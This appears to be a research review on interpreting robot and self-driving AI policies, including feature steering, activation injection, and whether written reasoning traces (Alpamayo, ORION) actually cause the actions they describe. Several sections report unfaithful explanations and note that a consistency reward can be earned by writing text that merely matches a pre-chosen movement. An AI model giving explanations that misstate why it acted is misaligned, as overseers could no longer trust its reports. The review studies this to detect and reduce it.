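| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

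The neurons had a large effect in the oven task but made the bottle grasp worse, so the words assigned to them don't reliably predict their effects. The observer is more dependable because researchers fit it to the robot's behaviour. But like CW-Net, it can detect only what someone decided to look for.

An observer that reads a robot's internal activity might let the robot warn that it is about to grab a mug by the rim. The warning would predict the grab without giving a reason for it, because the arm might not depend on that activity.

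### From steering to the cause of one action

As with CW-Net, an engineer could look for the cause of a movement by replaying the saved moment with a single value changed. Suppose the robot reached for a peach instead of a lemon while a feature named "peach" was active. The engineer would lower that feature to a level it has when the robot reaches for lemons. If the arm then went to the lemon, and equally large changes to other features made no difference, the "peach" feature would be a cause of the original reach.

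None of the four studies did this for a named feature and a single choice. Jin and colleagues came closest with an experiment on timing. They repeated runs in which the unchanged robot had succeeded, using the same starting positions, but removed a selected action-expert feature during only the last 30 steps before the expected finish. Success fell to 71%, compared with 92% when they removed a random feature instead. The robot evidently needed the selected feature during those steps, but the experiment doesn't show what the feature did.

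How prominent a feature is in a model's activations is also a poor guide to its importance. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that direction words in the instruction strongly affected the movements of the VLA GR00T N1.7 but barely changed its internal activations. A search for the most prominent features could miss this influence.

### Speaking a feature aloud

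Before a robot can mention a feature during a task, someone has to choose the feature's name and how active it must be to be mentioned. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) set both by a fixed rule. They write a list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". For each feature, they try several activation thresholds and compare the moments when the feature is above the threshold with the moments when each concept is true. They keep a name only if it reaches a minimum precision and recall on the runs used to choose it and again on separate runs.

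Suppose a feature exceeds its threshold in 50 camera frames, and the gripper is near the bowl in 47 of them. The precision is 94%, so the robot could mention the bowl when the feature is active. If the gripper is near the bowl in 200 frames altogether, recall is only 23.5%, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the gripper is away from the bowl.

Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a robot that closes its gripper before reaching a bowl. The feature for "gripper closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, so their system reports an early decision to close rather than a mistake about the bowl's position. Because this diagnosis depends on the second feature being inactive, it is only as reliable as that feature's recall.

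Ahmed and colleagues also test whether decision features affect the robot. In OpenVLA, holding a single feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 motions, up from at most 25%. This is much stronger evidence for a feature's label than a few matching words or video clips.

While the robot works, their system adds up weighted measures of the named features' recent activity and raises an alarm when the total stays above a limit for several frames. They set the limit so that only a small fraction of successful runs cause a false alarm. A language model then describes the features that contributed most. On π0.5, this method detected failures as well as one using the full activations, with half the false alarms. Because the total is a simple sum, it is possible to tell exactly which features set off the alarm, but this doesn't establish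 why the robot failed.

If a robot checks a feature ten times a second and is wrong 1% of the time, it makes six false statements a minute. Requiring the same result in three frames in a row helps less than one might expect, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same error. Labels also don't automatically carry over to a retrained SAE. When Jin and colleagues trained SAEs from different random starting points, at most two of the five highest-ranked features matched.

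Computing power is a smaller problem. Buurmeijer and colleagues' observer and controller added about 1% to the model's running time. Reading the features at one layer with an SAE the size of Jin and colleagues' adds roughly 0.2% to the multiplications in π0.5's image-and-language network and 2% to those in OpenVLA. Testing whether a feature affects the action takes longer, because the model has to run again with the feature changed.

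Speech may be too slow to report brief features. Jin and colleagues' real robot requested new movements every 50 steps at 30 steps a second, or about every 1.7 seconds. Saying "I am about to close the gripper" takes about that long, so the gripper might close before the sentence ends. A light could signal these features in time, while speech would suit features that last longer, such as which fruit the robot is going for.

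## Copying a robot's internal activity from one task into another

Grant and colleagues wanted to find out whether a VLA that fetches the soup is heading for the soup or repeating a movement to where the soup stood in training. They recorded whole layers of a robot's activations during one task, wrote them into the network during another, and observed which task the arm performed. This changes much more of the network's activity than steering a single feature does. The study covers five VLAs and ACT, a policy that takes no instruction, in more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated.

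### How activation injection works

Suppose task A is putting soup in a basket and task B is opening a drawer. The researchers first run task A successfully and save the activations at every step. They then start task B, with its own scene and instruction, and at each step t overwrite

H_B[t, ℓ] ← H_A[t, ℓ] for every chosen layer ℓ

where H[t, ℓ] stands for the activations of layer ℓ. The rest of the network runs as usual. In π0.5 they overwrite layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, at the 50 positions that stand for the next 50 movements. This is called activation injection. It extends activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another to find the parts that carry a behaviour.

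To decide which task the arm is doing, they compare directions of movement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions:

Δ = cos(injected, task A) − cos(injected, task B undisturbed)

If the hand moves by (3, 4) under injection, (4, 3) in task A and (4, −3) in an undisturbed task B, the injected movement has a similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 to task A and 0 to task B. The difference, Δ, is 0.96, so the hand is following task A.

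A value of Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 counts as a tie. The override rate is the share of cases that favour task A, leaving out ties. Leaving them out can change the rate a lot. If 50 runs out of 100 clearly follow A, 2 clearly follow B and 48 are ties, the override rate is 50/52, or 96%. If each tie is instead counted for the task it leans towards, however slightly, and 38 of the 48 lean towards B, the rate drops to 60/100, or 60%.

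| Model | Runs | Override rate, ties left out | Override rate, ties counted | Task B still completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8%* | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7%* | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

(* Measured from the hand's velocity instead of the commands, on somewhat fewer runs.)

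Only π0.5 has a high rate with every way of counting. For X-VLA, 60% of steps were ties, and counting them with the original measure gives a rate of 39.5%. GR00T had few ties, so its rate fell to 6.7% mostly because the measure changed. Its commands often resembled those of task A, but the robot's hand rarely moved as it does in task A.

SmolVLA's 52.1% averages two experiments. Injecting into its action expert gave 78.6%, while injecting into its image-and-language network gave only 25.6%, mostly because the arm stalled. Grant and colleagues attribute the low overall rate to the way SmolVLA interleaves its two networks. But they replaced only part of each layer's output in SmolVLA and let the rest of the live activity through, which could explain the low rate equally well. In ACT, the injection did not change the output, so the test gives no information about that model.

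To test whether any large disturbance would have the same effect, the researchers injected random activations of the same overall size in 200 runs of π0.5. The arm's movements were closer to task A in 45.5% of runs, about what chance would give. In another test, they shuffled the recorded steps, and the override rate fell only from 100% to 87%. The effect therefore depends much more on the content of the recording than on its order.

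### The same test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues also trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks for a UR10e industrial arm. Without intervention, the model succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They then swapped activations between the task of putting a soft toy in a bowl and the task of stacking a grey block on a blue one.

| Activity during the run | Told to move the toy, stacked the blocks | Told to stack the blocks, moved the toy |
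|---|---|---|
| Recorded from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Undisturbed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight runs that did not follow the injected toy task, the arm first reached for the toy and went off course only after failing to grip it. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position and repeated the injection. In all 50 runs, the hand went to the recorded position and closed on air, or on the wrong block if one was there.

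For π0.5, these results follow almost entirely from the choice of layers. Layer 17, counting from 0, is the last layer of the action expert. Only the output step comes after it, and that step has no access to the camera images, so replacing all of layer 17 in effect replaces the output. The results therefore give little support to Grant and colleagues' interpretation that π0.5 stores a task as a path to fixed coordinates, even though they seem to fit it.

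The study contains evidence for this. The action expert builds its movements from random starting numbers. When it starts from the same numbers as the recorded run, the injected model outputs exactly the recorded movements. The researchers reused those numbers on the real arm, so the arm replayed the recorded movements and would have missed the toy even if the policy had represented its location perfectly.

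Partial injection is more informative because some of the live activity remains. In simulation, mixing recorded and live activity equally still made the arm follow task A in 34 of 35 runs. With a quarter recorded, the arm followed task A in only 4 of 35 runs, though it also completed task B less often. Even partial injection measures only how strongly the recording affects the arm's behavior, not how the policy normally finds its target.

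Without injection, the real arm went to the moved object, so the 50 misses can't show that this policy ignores what it sees. In simulation, policies often fail when objects move, even without injection. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark on which π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. Finding the cause of those failures requires other experiments, which either leave the network unchanged or change it early enough for the later layers to respond to the scene.

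### Does the robot need the instruction?

One such experiment changes only the instruction. The table shows success rates with the correct instruction and with no instruction on two sets of simulated tasks. In LIBERO-Object, the scene largely shows which task to do, while in LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene.

| Model | Object, correct | Object, none | Goal, correct | Goal, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
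| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0% | not given | not given |

*APT* (2026) contains a short derivation of why training allows a policy to ignore words. With v for the picture, ℓ for the instruction and a for the movement,

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

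The left side is how much the instruction improves a prediction of the movement once the picture is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains given the picture. If each training scene appears with only one task, the right side is zero, and a policy that doesn't use the instruction can fit the recordings as well as one that does. With ten equally common tasks in one scene, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the policy has to use the instruction. This matches the much larger losses on LIBERO-Goal.

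When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 under the ordinary instruction. The sample is small, but there is no sign that "do not" made the robot less likely to do the task.

The model still contained information about the prompt. Linear probes, which are formulas like Buurmeijer and colleagues' observer, could use activity in the late layers to distinguish types of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy. But the robot's movement does not necessarily depend on that information. A probe could also separate these prompts by their wording alone, even if the model did not represent what "do not" means.

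### A request can select a place instead of an object

Grant and colleagues also changed the object's name in the instruction and found no significant change in where π0.5's hand ended up. They conclude that the name starts the task but does not determine the destination. The hand's final position is a poor test of this in LIBERO-Object's grocery tasks, because every item goes into the same basket and the hand should end there whichever item it picked up.

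Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed, which is a better measure. They tested six VLAs on five of these tasks. When the requested object had swapped places with another, five of the models almost always closed the gripper on whatever now stood in its old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the requested object in 42 of 200 runs.

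When the scene stayed the same but the request named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the place that belonged to the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in training. So the request redirected these three models, but mostly to a location learned in training.

π0.5 did register where the object really was. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the network's attention from the word to the image followed the bottle. To find out whether this affected the arm, they blocked one of two routes from the instruction to the movement. On the first route, image patches take in the object's name, and the action expert then reads those patches. On the second, the action expert reads the instruction directly.

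| Connection blocked | Runs in which π0.5 reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Instruction to image | 0 of 200 |
| Instruction to action | 64 of 200 |

(The count of 29 uses a stricter rule than the earlier 42.)

The first route moves the arm toward the object, and the second moves it toward the object's usual position. When everything is in its usual position, both routes lead to the same spot, so blocking the second had little effect, and π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs.

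Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, reach a similar conclusion but disagree with the idea of fixed coordinates. They labelled 381 runs of π0.5 in altered tasks. The robot performed a behaviour from training in 69% of them, and its movement became incoherent in only 4%. When they shifted the target by ten centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm went to the wrong object at its new position in all nine runs. The instruction seems to select a familiar movement, which the robot then adjusts using vision.

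Another form of injection lets the action expert keep computing but replaces what it reads from the image-and-language network with a version from another task. The arm ended closer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none without the replacement, but it never completed that task.

Grant and colleagues found clearer evidence that an instruction can matter. They replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single direction, taken from runs with the true instruction, to the activations in layer 2 of the image-and-language network. π0.5 completed the chosen LIBERO-Goal task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 2 with a direction from another task. Because most of the network comes after layer 2, π0.5 still had to use the camera images to carry out the task.

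### Whether an edited network works like an undisturbed one

An edit this early also risks making later layers respond in ways they never would without it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), who were not involved in the robot study, show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer and plays no part in normal operation.

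Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could detect edits that work through a hidden pathway. They built such pathways into four language models and kept them inactive on every ordinary test prompt. An edited activation's distance from natural ones was a poor indicator of whether the edit had worked through a hidden pathway, and was sometimes worse than guessing. In unmodified models, the problem was rare in GPT-2 and Pythia, but about 30% of the successes in one test of Qwen2.5-7B were suspect.

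No one has run this check on a VLA. The random-direction control shows that the right content is necessary, but a hidden pathway could also depend on content. The same doubt applies to Zhang and colleagues' blocking experiment, although the robot's near-perfect result in familiar scenes shows that blocking the direct route doesn't damage its general ability to grasp.

### Changes of wording

If an instruction works partly as a cue for a familiar movement, an unfamiliar phrase may fail even when its meaning is clear. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 always turned on a simulated stove when told to "switch on the stove" or "fire up the stove", but succeeded in 6% of runs with "turn on the stove" and 2% with "switch on the hot plate". In one task, replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate by 56 percentage points.

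They searched for such pairs, so these are extreme cases. Among pairs from tasks that π0.5 had trained on, 44% showed a large difference, compared with 5% for other tasks. Watts and Cui suggest that success on the trained tasks depends partly on memorised phrases. They also had a language model derive rewriting rules from the results, such as changing "hot plate" to "stove". Applying the rules before the robot moved raised success on trained tasks from 93.6% to 97.8%.

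*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* looks for the effect of wording inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The study gives a model an altered instruction, restores the original activation in one layer and measures

effect = error with the layer restored − error without it

where the error is the distance from the movement in a human demonstration. A large effect means that the layer carries information the movement depends on. Besides direction words, empty instructions had strong effects. Synonyms had weak ones, and so did the names of objects that were not in the scene. In GR00T, naming an absent object mattered about as little as using a synonym.

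The weak effect of synonyms is consistent with the stove result because this study averaged over 10,000 recorded moments, whereas Watts and Cui looked for the worst phrases and let the robot finish the task. The study also estimated each effect from gradients, which is faster. These estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, so a robot that used them to explain itself could name the wrong layer.

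Instructions about how to do a task may have even less influence. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) repeated failed attempts with a spoken-style correction, the opposite correction, or no correction. The models did not clearly follow the corrections. If a robot succeeds after a person says "further left", the second attempt may have succeeded by chance.

### Features that can go missing without effect

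Grant and colleagues also trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and matched their features to 79 concepts, such as "open" and "bowl". Removing one feature left success unchanged in 28% of the concept-task pairs they tested in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5 and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. They think several features often carry the same concept. If so, an engineer who removes a "bowl" feature and sees no change can't conclude that the bowl was irrelevant, because another feature may have carried the same information.

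An accurate reconstruction could still ruin behaviour, as in Jin and colleagues' tests. One kind of autoencoder averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 movement positions. It reproduced more than 95% of the activations' variation, but putting its output back into the network cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. With autoencoders that treated each position separately, the success rate was 81.3%.

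The 5% of variance lost by averaging activations can contain the information needed to control the arm. Suppose the activations have a variance of 19 between scenes and 1 between the movements within a scene. Averaging over the movements keeps 19/20, or 95%, of the variance but erases every difference between reaching, gripping and letting go. A robot that read its features from this average could perhaps identify the task, but not which of the three movements it was about to make.

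The damage also depends on how researchers insert the autoencoder's output into the model. At one layer of OpenVLA-OFT, no runs succeeded with averaging when the reconstruction replaced the original activations, but 73.3% succeeded when researchers added only the autoencoder's changes to the originals. X-VLA did better with averaging than without it, so a method that works on one VLA can make another fail.

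### "Because you asked for the soup"

Suppose a robot hands over the soup and says, "I picked this up because you asked for the soup." That explanation could be false even if the person did ask for the soup. OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of such tasks with no instruction at all, so for that model the request was usually not the reason for the action.

Two changes can separate the possible reasons. One is to request another object on the table, and the other is to move the soup.

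| Another object requested | Soup moved | Truthful reason for picking up the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Same movement | Hand goes to the old place | "This is the movement I learned for this scene" |
| Hand goes to that object's usual place | Hand goes to the old place | "You asked for soup, and soup was here in training" |
| Hand goes to that object | Hand follows the soup | "You asked for soup, and I can see it here" |

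In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA fit the first row, π0 and π0-FAST fit the second, and π0.5 mostly fit the second but sometimes the third.

Changing a robot's instruction is a better test of whether it follows the request than leaving the instruction empty. SmolVLA failed all 500 of Grant and colleagues' runs without an instruction, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a different request barely changed where it went. It may need a familiar kind of sentence to get started, even if the object named in it, such as "soup", makes little difference. However, the two studies may have used differently trained versions of SmolVLA.

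A robot could run the first test before it speaks, by feeding the same picture to the network with another object's name and comparing the planned movements. Moving the soup would require an edited picture. For π0.5, the two routes that Zhang and colleagues blocked offer an alternative. With v for the direction in which the action expert is about to adjust its planned movement,

v_sight = v − v(image cannot read the object's name)

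v_habit = v − v(action cannot read the instruction)

The researchers correct the robot by adding five times v_sight and subtracting v_habit, which raised success with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% in LIBERO-Object. Each adjustment takes two extra runs of the action expert, and each plan takes one extra run of the main network. A person could also use these two differences to check whether sight and habit were pulling the arm in different directions, but no one has tested them as an explanation. They would not help with every object, since v_sight did not reliably point to the bottle of barbecue sauce.

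Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated tasks and from models fine-tuned on recordings in which a given instruction usually calls for much the same movement. The real-arm injections cover one model and one pair of tasks. Different training can change the true reason for a robot's action. On a real UR5e arm, Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 400 demonstrations of tasks in a single layout, and it succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects in new positions. With 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, and training that paired the same instruction with different movements, it succeeded in 35 of 40. Both robots might produce the explanation that they reached for the soup because they saw it there, and an engineer would have to test each robot to know whether its explanation is true.

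## Robot models that write out their reasoning before they act

Some VLAs write a short text about the scene and their plan before they move, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A person beside the robot can read this text in plain language before the movement, without searching the network's activations. But the text explains the movement only if the robot would have moved differently after writing something else.

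### From picture to text to movement

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to its input and starts again. A reasoning VLA does the same with camera images and an instruction in its input. Once the text is complete, the model generates the movement from the images and the text together. With o for everything the robot senses and is told, z for the trace and a for the action, the probability of a certain text followed by a certain action is

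p(z, a | o) = p(z | o) · p(a | z, o)

Suppose that when a car detects a cyclist, it writes "slow down" with probability 0.8, and that once it has written this, it brakes with probability 0.9. So it does both in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the cases where it detects a cyclist.

The last term contains the images o as well as the text z, so the model can choose a movement directly from the images without using its own text. CW-Net's reward layer receives only concept values, so it can't bypass them in this way. A reasoning VLA needs the images because an instruction such as "slow down" doesn't give the kerb's position.

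The table shows two invented cars that behave identically until someone changes the text.

| Picture | Text | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist ahead | "Slow down" (its own) | brakes | brakes |
| Empty road | "Keep speed" (its own) | keeps speed | keeps speed |
| Empty road | "Slow down" (swapped in) | brakes | keeps speed |

In ordinary driving, the text and the movement always agree in both cars, so only the swap shows that the text controls the brakes in car A and has no effect in car B.

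### Embodied chain of thought

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, brought this method to robot arms. They trained OpenVLA to restate its task, write a plan, pick the current step and name a simple movement such as "move left". The model then writes where the gripper and the objects are in the image before it outputs the robot's movement. These positions are meant to tie its reasoning to the scene as well as the task.

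Zawalski and colleagues used software to generate the training text from 60,000 existing demonstrations, in which people had steered the arm. Other networks described each scene and found the objects, and a program worked out the movement label from what the arm did over the next four steps. Google's Gemini then wrote a plan that fitted all this, with a brief reason for each step. The reasons are therefore a language model's post-hoc explanations of human movements. The robot model learns to write its reasons before it moves, but this doesn't guarantee that its movements depend on them.

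Writing out the reasoning raised the success rate on tasks with unfamiliar objects, instructions and spatial relations by 28 percentage points, compared with an OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations without reasoning. People could also correct the robot by editing its reasoning in plain language, an early sign that its movements depended on what it wrote.

To write out its reasoning, the model had to generate 350 tokens per step instead of 7. To save time, it can keep its plan for several steps, or a second copy of the model can update the plan in the background. In both cases the robot may act on a plan written for an earlier image, so someone who reads the written reasoning to find out why the arm just moved may get a slightly outdated reason.

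### NVIDIA's Alpamayo models

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first of NVIDIA's open driving models that reason in text. The company renamed the model Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes its reasoning, and then produces a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. An action expert generates the path as a series of accelerations and curvatures so that a car can follow it.

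NVIDIA's researchers found three faults in the reasoning texts that earlier driving models had learned from. Some texts gave vague advice, such as to be cautious. Others mentioned irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather, or events from later in the video that the driver could not have known about. For NVIDIA's own texts, called Chain of Causation, labellers choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, which includes yielding and changing lanes. They then note only causes that were visible before the decision. These causes don't have to come from a fixed list, so labellers can include ones that nobody anticipated, such as a dog.

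After the model had learned to imitate these texts, NVIDIA trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Outputs scored higher when another model rated their reasoning as good and when the text agreed with the path. The paper reports that this training improved reasoning quality by 45% and agreement by 37%.

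According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, each have 10 billion parameters and learned from 80,000 hours of driving. NVIDIA's model card *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) lists about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million reasoning traces as training data for the much larger model released in August 2026. That model's action expert uses the internal activations of the model's larger network, so it has access to more than the written reasoning.

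NVIDIA also reports scores for reasoning on recorded scenes, based on comparing each model's text with reference labels. Alpamayo 2 Super gets 0.433, Alpamayo 1.5 gets 0.414, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 gets 0.502. A high score means that the text gives a good reason for driving in a certain way, but it doesn't establish that the model chose its own path for that reason.

Alpamayo 2 Super can also label other people's driving videos with reasons for the car's actions. By default, it does this with access to the path the car went on to take, so its explanations are post hoc. An engineer who finds one of its texts in a database should check whether the model wrote it before planning a path or after seeing one.

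### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Alpamayo-R1* reports up to 12% better planning on difficult cases than a version that produces only paths. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether reasoning is functional, meaning that it improves the robot's performance, from whether it is faithful. A gain like *Alpamayo-R1*'s shows only that the reasoning is functional. For example, a model could drive better because training on reasons taught it to notice cyclists, even if its paths no longer depended on what it wrote.

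Foutter and colleagues divide a driving trace into a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision (z₃), such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". They call a policy mechanistically faithful if changing any part of the trace changes the action in the way that the new text implies, with no other route from the picture to the action. In symbols, for a trace with K parts,

p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁) = E[p(a | z_K)]

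"Do" means that researchers overwrite part k with z′ₖ, whatever the model would have written there. The model then writes the remaining parts, and E averages over the different ways it might continue. If the overwritten part is the decision itself, nothing remains to be written and the condition becomes

p(a | do(z₃ = "turn right"), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃ = "turn right")

For example, a car's driving policy might write "lane keeping" on a straight road. Researchers replace this text with "turn right" and leave the image unchanged. A mechanistically faithful policy must then produce a path that turns right. If the path still follows the lane, the image has influenced the action without going through the written reasoning, and "lane keeping" was not the real reason.

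Read literally, the definition is too strict for a working car. Its right-hand side doesn't contain o, so the car would have to turn right without using the picture to find the side road. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge their strong assumption that each part of the trace sums up everything relevant before it. A weaker definition is more practical for an engineer. It requires the text to determine which manoeuvre the car makes but lets the picture determine the manoeuvre's exact shape.

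Overwriting traces is impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues also define behavioural faithfulness, which needs only the traces a model writes by itself. They check five pairs for consistency: picture and scene description, description and justification, justification and decision, decision and path, and justification and path. A trace passes only if all five pairs are consistent.

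A mechanistically faithful policy always passes consistency checks if the checks are correct, because each part follows from the one before. Car B in the invented example would also pass every time, although its text has no influence on its brakes. Consistency checks can therefore expose some unfaithful explanations, but they can't prove that an explanation is faithful.

### Two driving models with opposite results

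In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found a real model that resembles car B. They tested three driving models in a simulator, first checking whether each model's text agreed with its driving and then replacing the text.

Agreement was measured by sorting each text and each movement into speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. The movements of one model, ORION, matched its text in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5 did much worse, with a match in only 13% of cases as it approached a stopped car in its lane. Anyone going by agreement alone would trust ORION's explanations more.

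Replacing the text reversed this. Nguyen and colleagues took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. They then shuffled its words, and finally replaced it with a single repeated word from ORION's usual scene descriptions.

| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A text that had made it brake | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
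| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| "Depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's text affects its driving, but the meaning of the text doesn't matter. Of the texts the researchers wrote by hand, only an order to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual. When its text and movements agree in ordinary driving, this is most likely because both respond to the same picture.

For Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning did matter:

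| Text given to Alpamayo 1.5 | Change in planned distance over 2 seconds | Change in distance driven after 5.9 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text, put back in | 0 | −0.6 m |
| Speed up | +0.08 m | +0.2 m |
| Brake for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −14.9 m |
| Brake for a car | −0.39 m | −20.1 m |

The first row is a control. Putting a model's own text back in left its planned path exactly the same in every test, so the swapping procedure itself doesn't change the path. The changes of −0.6 and +0.2 metres in the last column could be due to chance, so an order to speed up had no clear effect on the distance driven. There is better evidence for such an effect on another road, where Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck because it wrote about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. It failed to finish in all four attempts, but when the researchers inserted an order to accelerate, it finished every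 time. As far as this test can tell, the text about speed bumps correctly explained why the car had stopped, even though there were none on the road.

In the simulator, false text in the reasoning that steers the car could override its response to an obstacle that was easy to miss, but not to one that filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that linking text closely to action makes explanations faithful but also lets mistakes in the text affect how the car drives.

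The claim that consistency is necessary for faithfulness applies to policies that choose their actions from the text alone. Alpamayo 1.5 also uses its images, so its low agreement does not contradict the claim. Part of the disagreement also comes from timing, because the car starts braking early and the text keeps calling for it to slow down after it has nearly stopped.

These effects would probably be smaller on real roads. Both Alpamayo models learned from real video, and Nguyen and colleagues think that the simulator's artificial pictures weakened their vision and made them rely more on the text. ORION, unlike them, had trained in the same simulator. The text affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as much as Alpamayo 1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this difference to the later model's reinforcement learning, although it also has a newer image-and-language network.

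### Training a model to be consistent

Reinforcement learning that improves the paths a driving model plans doesn't necessarily improve the reasons it writes. Foutter and colleagues compared versions of the driving model Alpamayo from before and after this training on 200 driving scenes. For each scene, an annotator saw the picture with both versions' written reasoning, and judged whether the two differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version had planned the more accurate path.

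Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the later version also had the better text. But paths often improved when the text was unchanged or worse, and sometimes when neither version's text fitted the scene. The researchers call the link between text and path quality inconclusive. The 200 scenes were divided into six categories, so some groups must be small. The comparison also can't show how the text affects the path in either version, because training changed the rest of the network at the same time.

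Foutter and colleagues then made consistency part of the training goal. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to apply the five checks to 40,000 traces, some with deliberate contradictions, and trained a smaller model called Pinocchio to reproduce its labels. On 100 traces, Gemini's labels had matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Pinocchio matched the labels on new traces with a balanced accuracy of 87%, a measure that gives consistent and inconsistent pairs equal weight.

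A driving model then received the reward

reward = −(path error) + Σ log c

where c is Pinocchio's probability that a pair is consistent and the sum runs over the five pairs. If every c is 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.1, the sum is −2.72. With equal weights, a single contradiction costs the model as much as 2.2 metres of average path error.

The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. Gemini judged the consistency.

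| Training after imitation | Average path error | Traces that passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasons that match an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward for accurate paths and for passing Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's gain is 18 percentage points over training for accurate paths alone and 4 points over the reward for expert-like reasons, with slightly lower accuracy. Some of this gain may reflect biases in how Gemini judges, since Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and graded the final test. The model trained with Pinocchio was worse at describing the scene than the one rewarded for expert-like reasons (69% against 77%), but its paths fitted the text better, which gave it the advantage.

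The more serious problem is that a model can earn this reward either by learning to move as it has written or by learning to write text that fits the movement it was going to make anyway. Foutter and colleagues say their checks can't distinguish between the two.

They also altered 66 German scenes with an image generator, adding fires, falling cyclists and vehicles driving the wrong way. Their model recognised the hazard and responded to it consistently in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is only two scenes. More notably, every model failed in more than nine out of ten cases.

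### Correcting the text while the model writes it

Instead of retraining a model, engineers can correct its text before it acts. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tried this on Alpamayo 1.5 and on DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms. For each one they trained a separate network, TRUST, to estimate after every token how likely the finished text is to be correct. "Correct" here means that the text fits the picture and proposes a suitable action, in the judgement of another AI model. If the estimate falls too low, TRUST adjusts the probabilities of the ten likeliest next tokens:

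new p(w) ∝ p(w) · exp(β · (v(w) − v̄))

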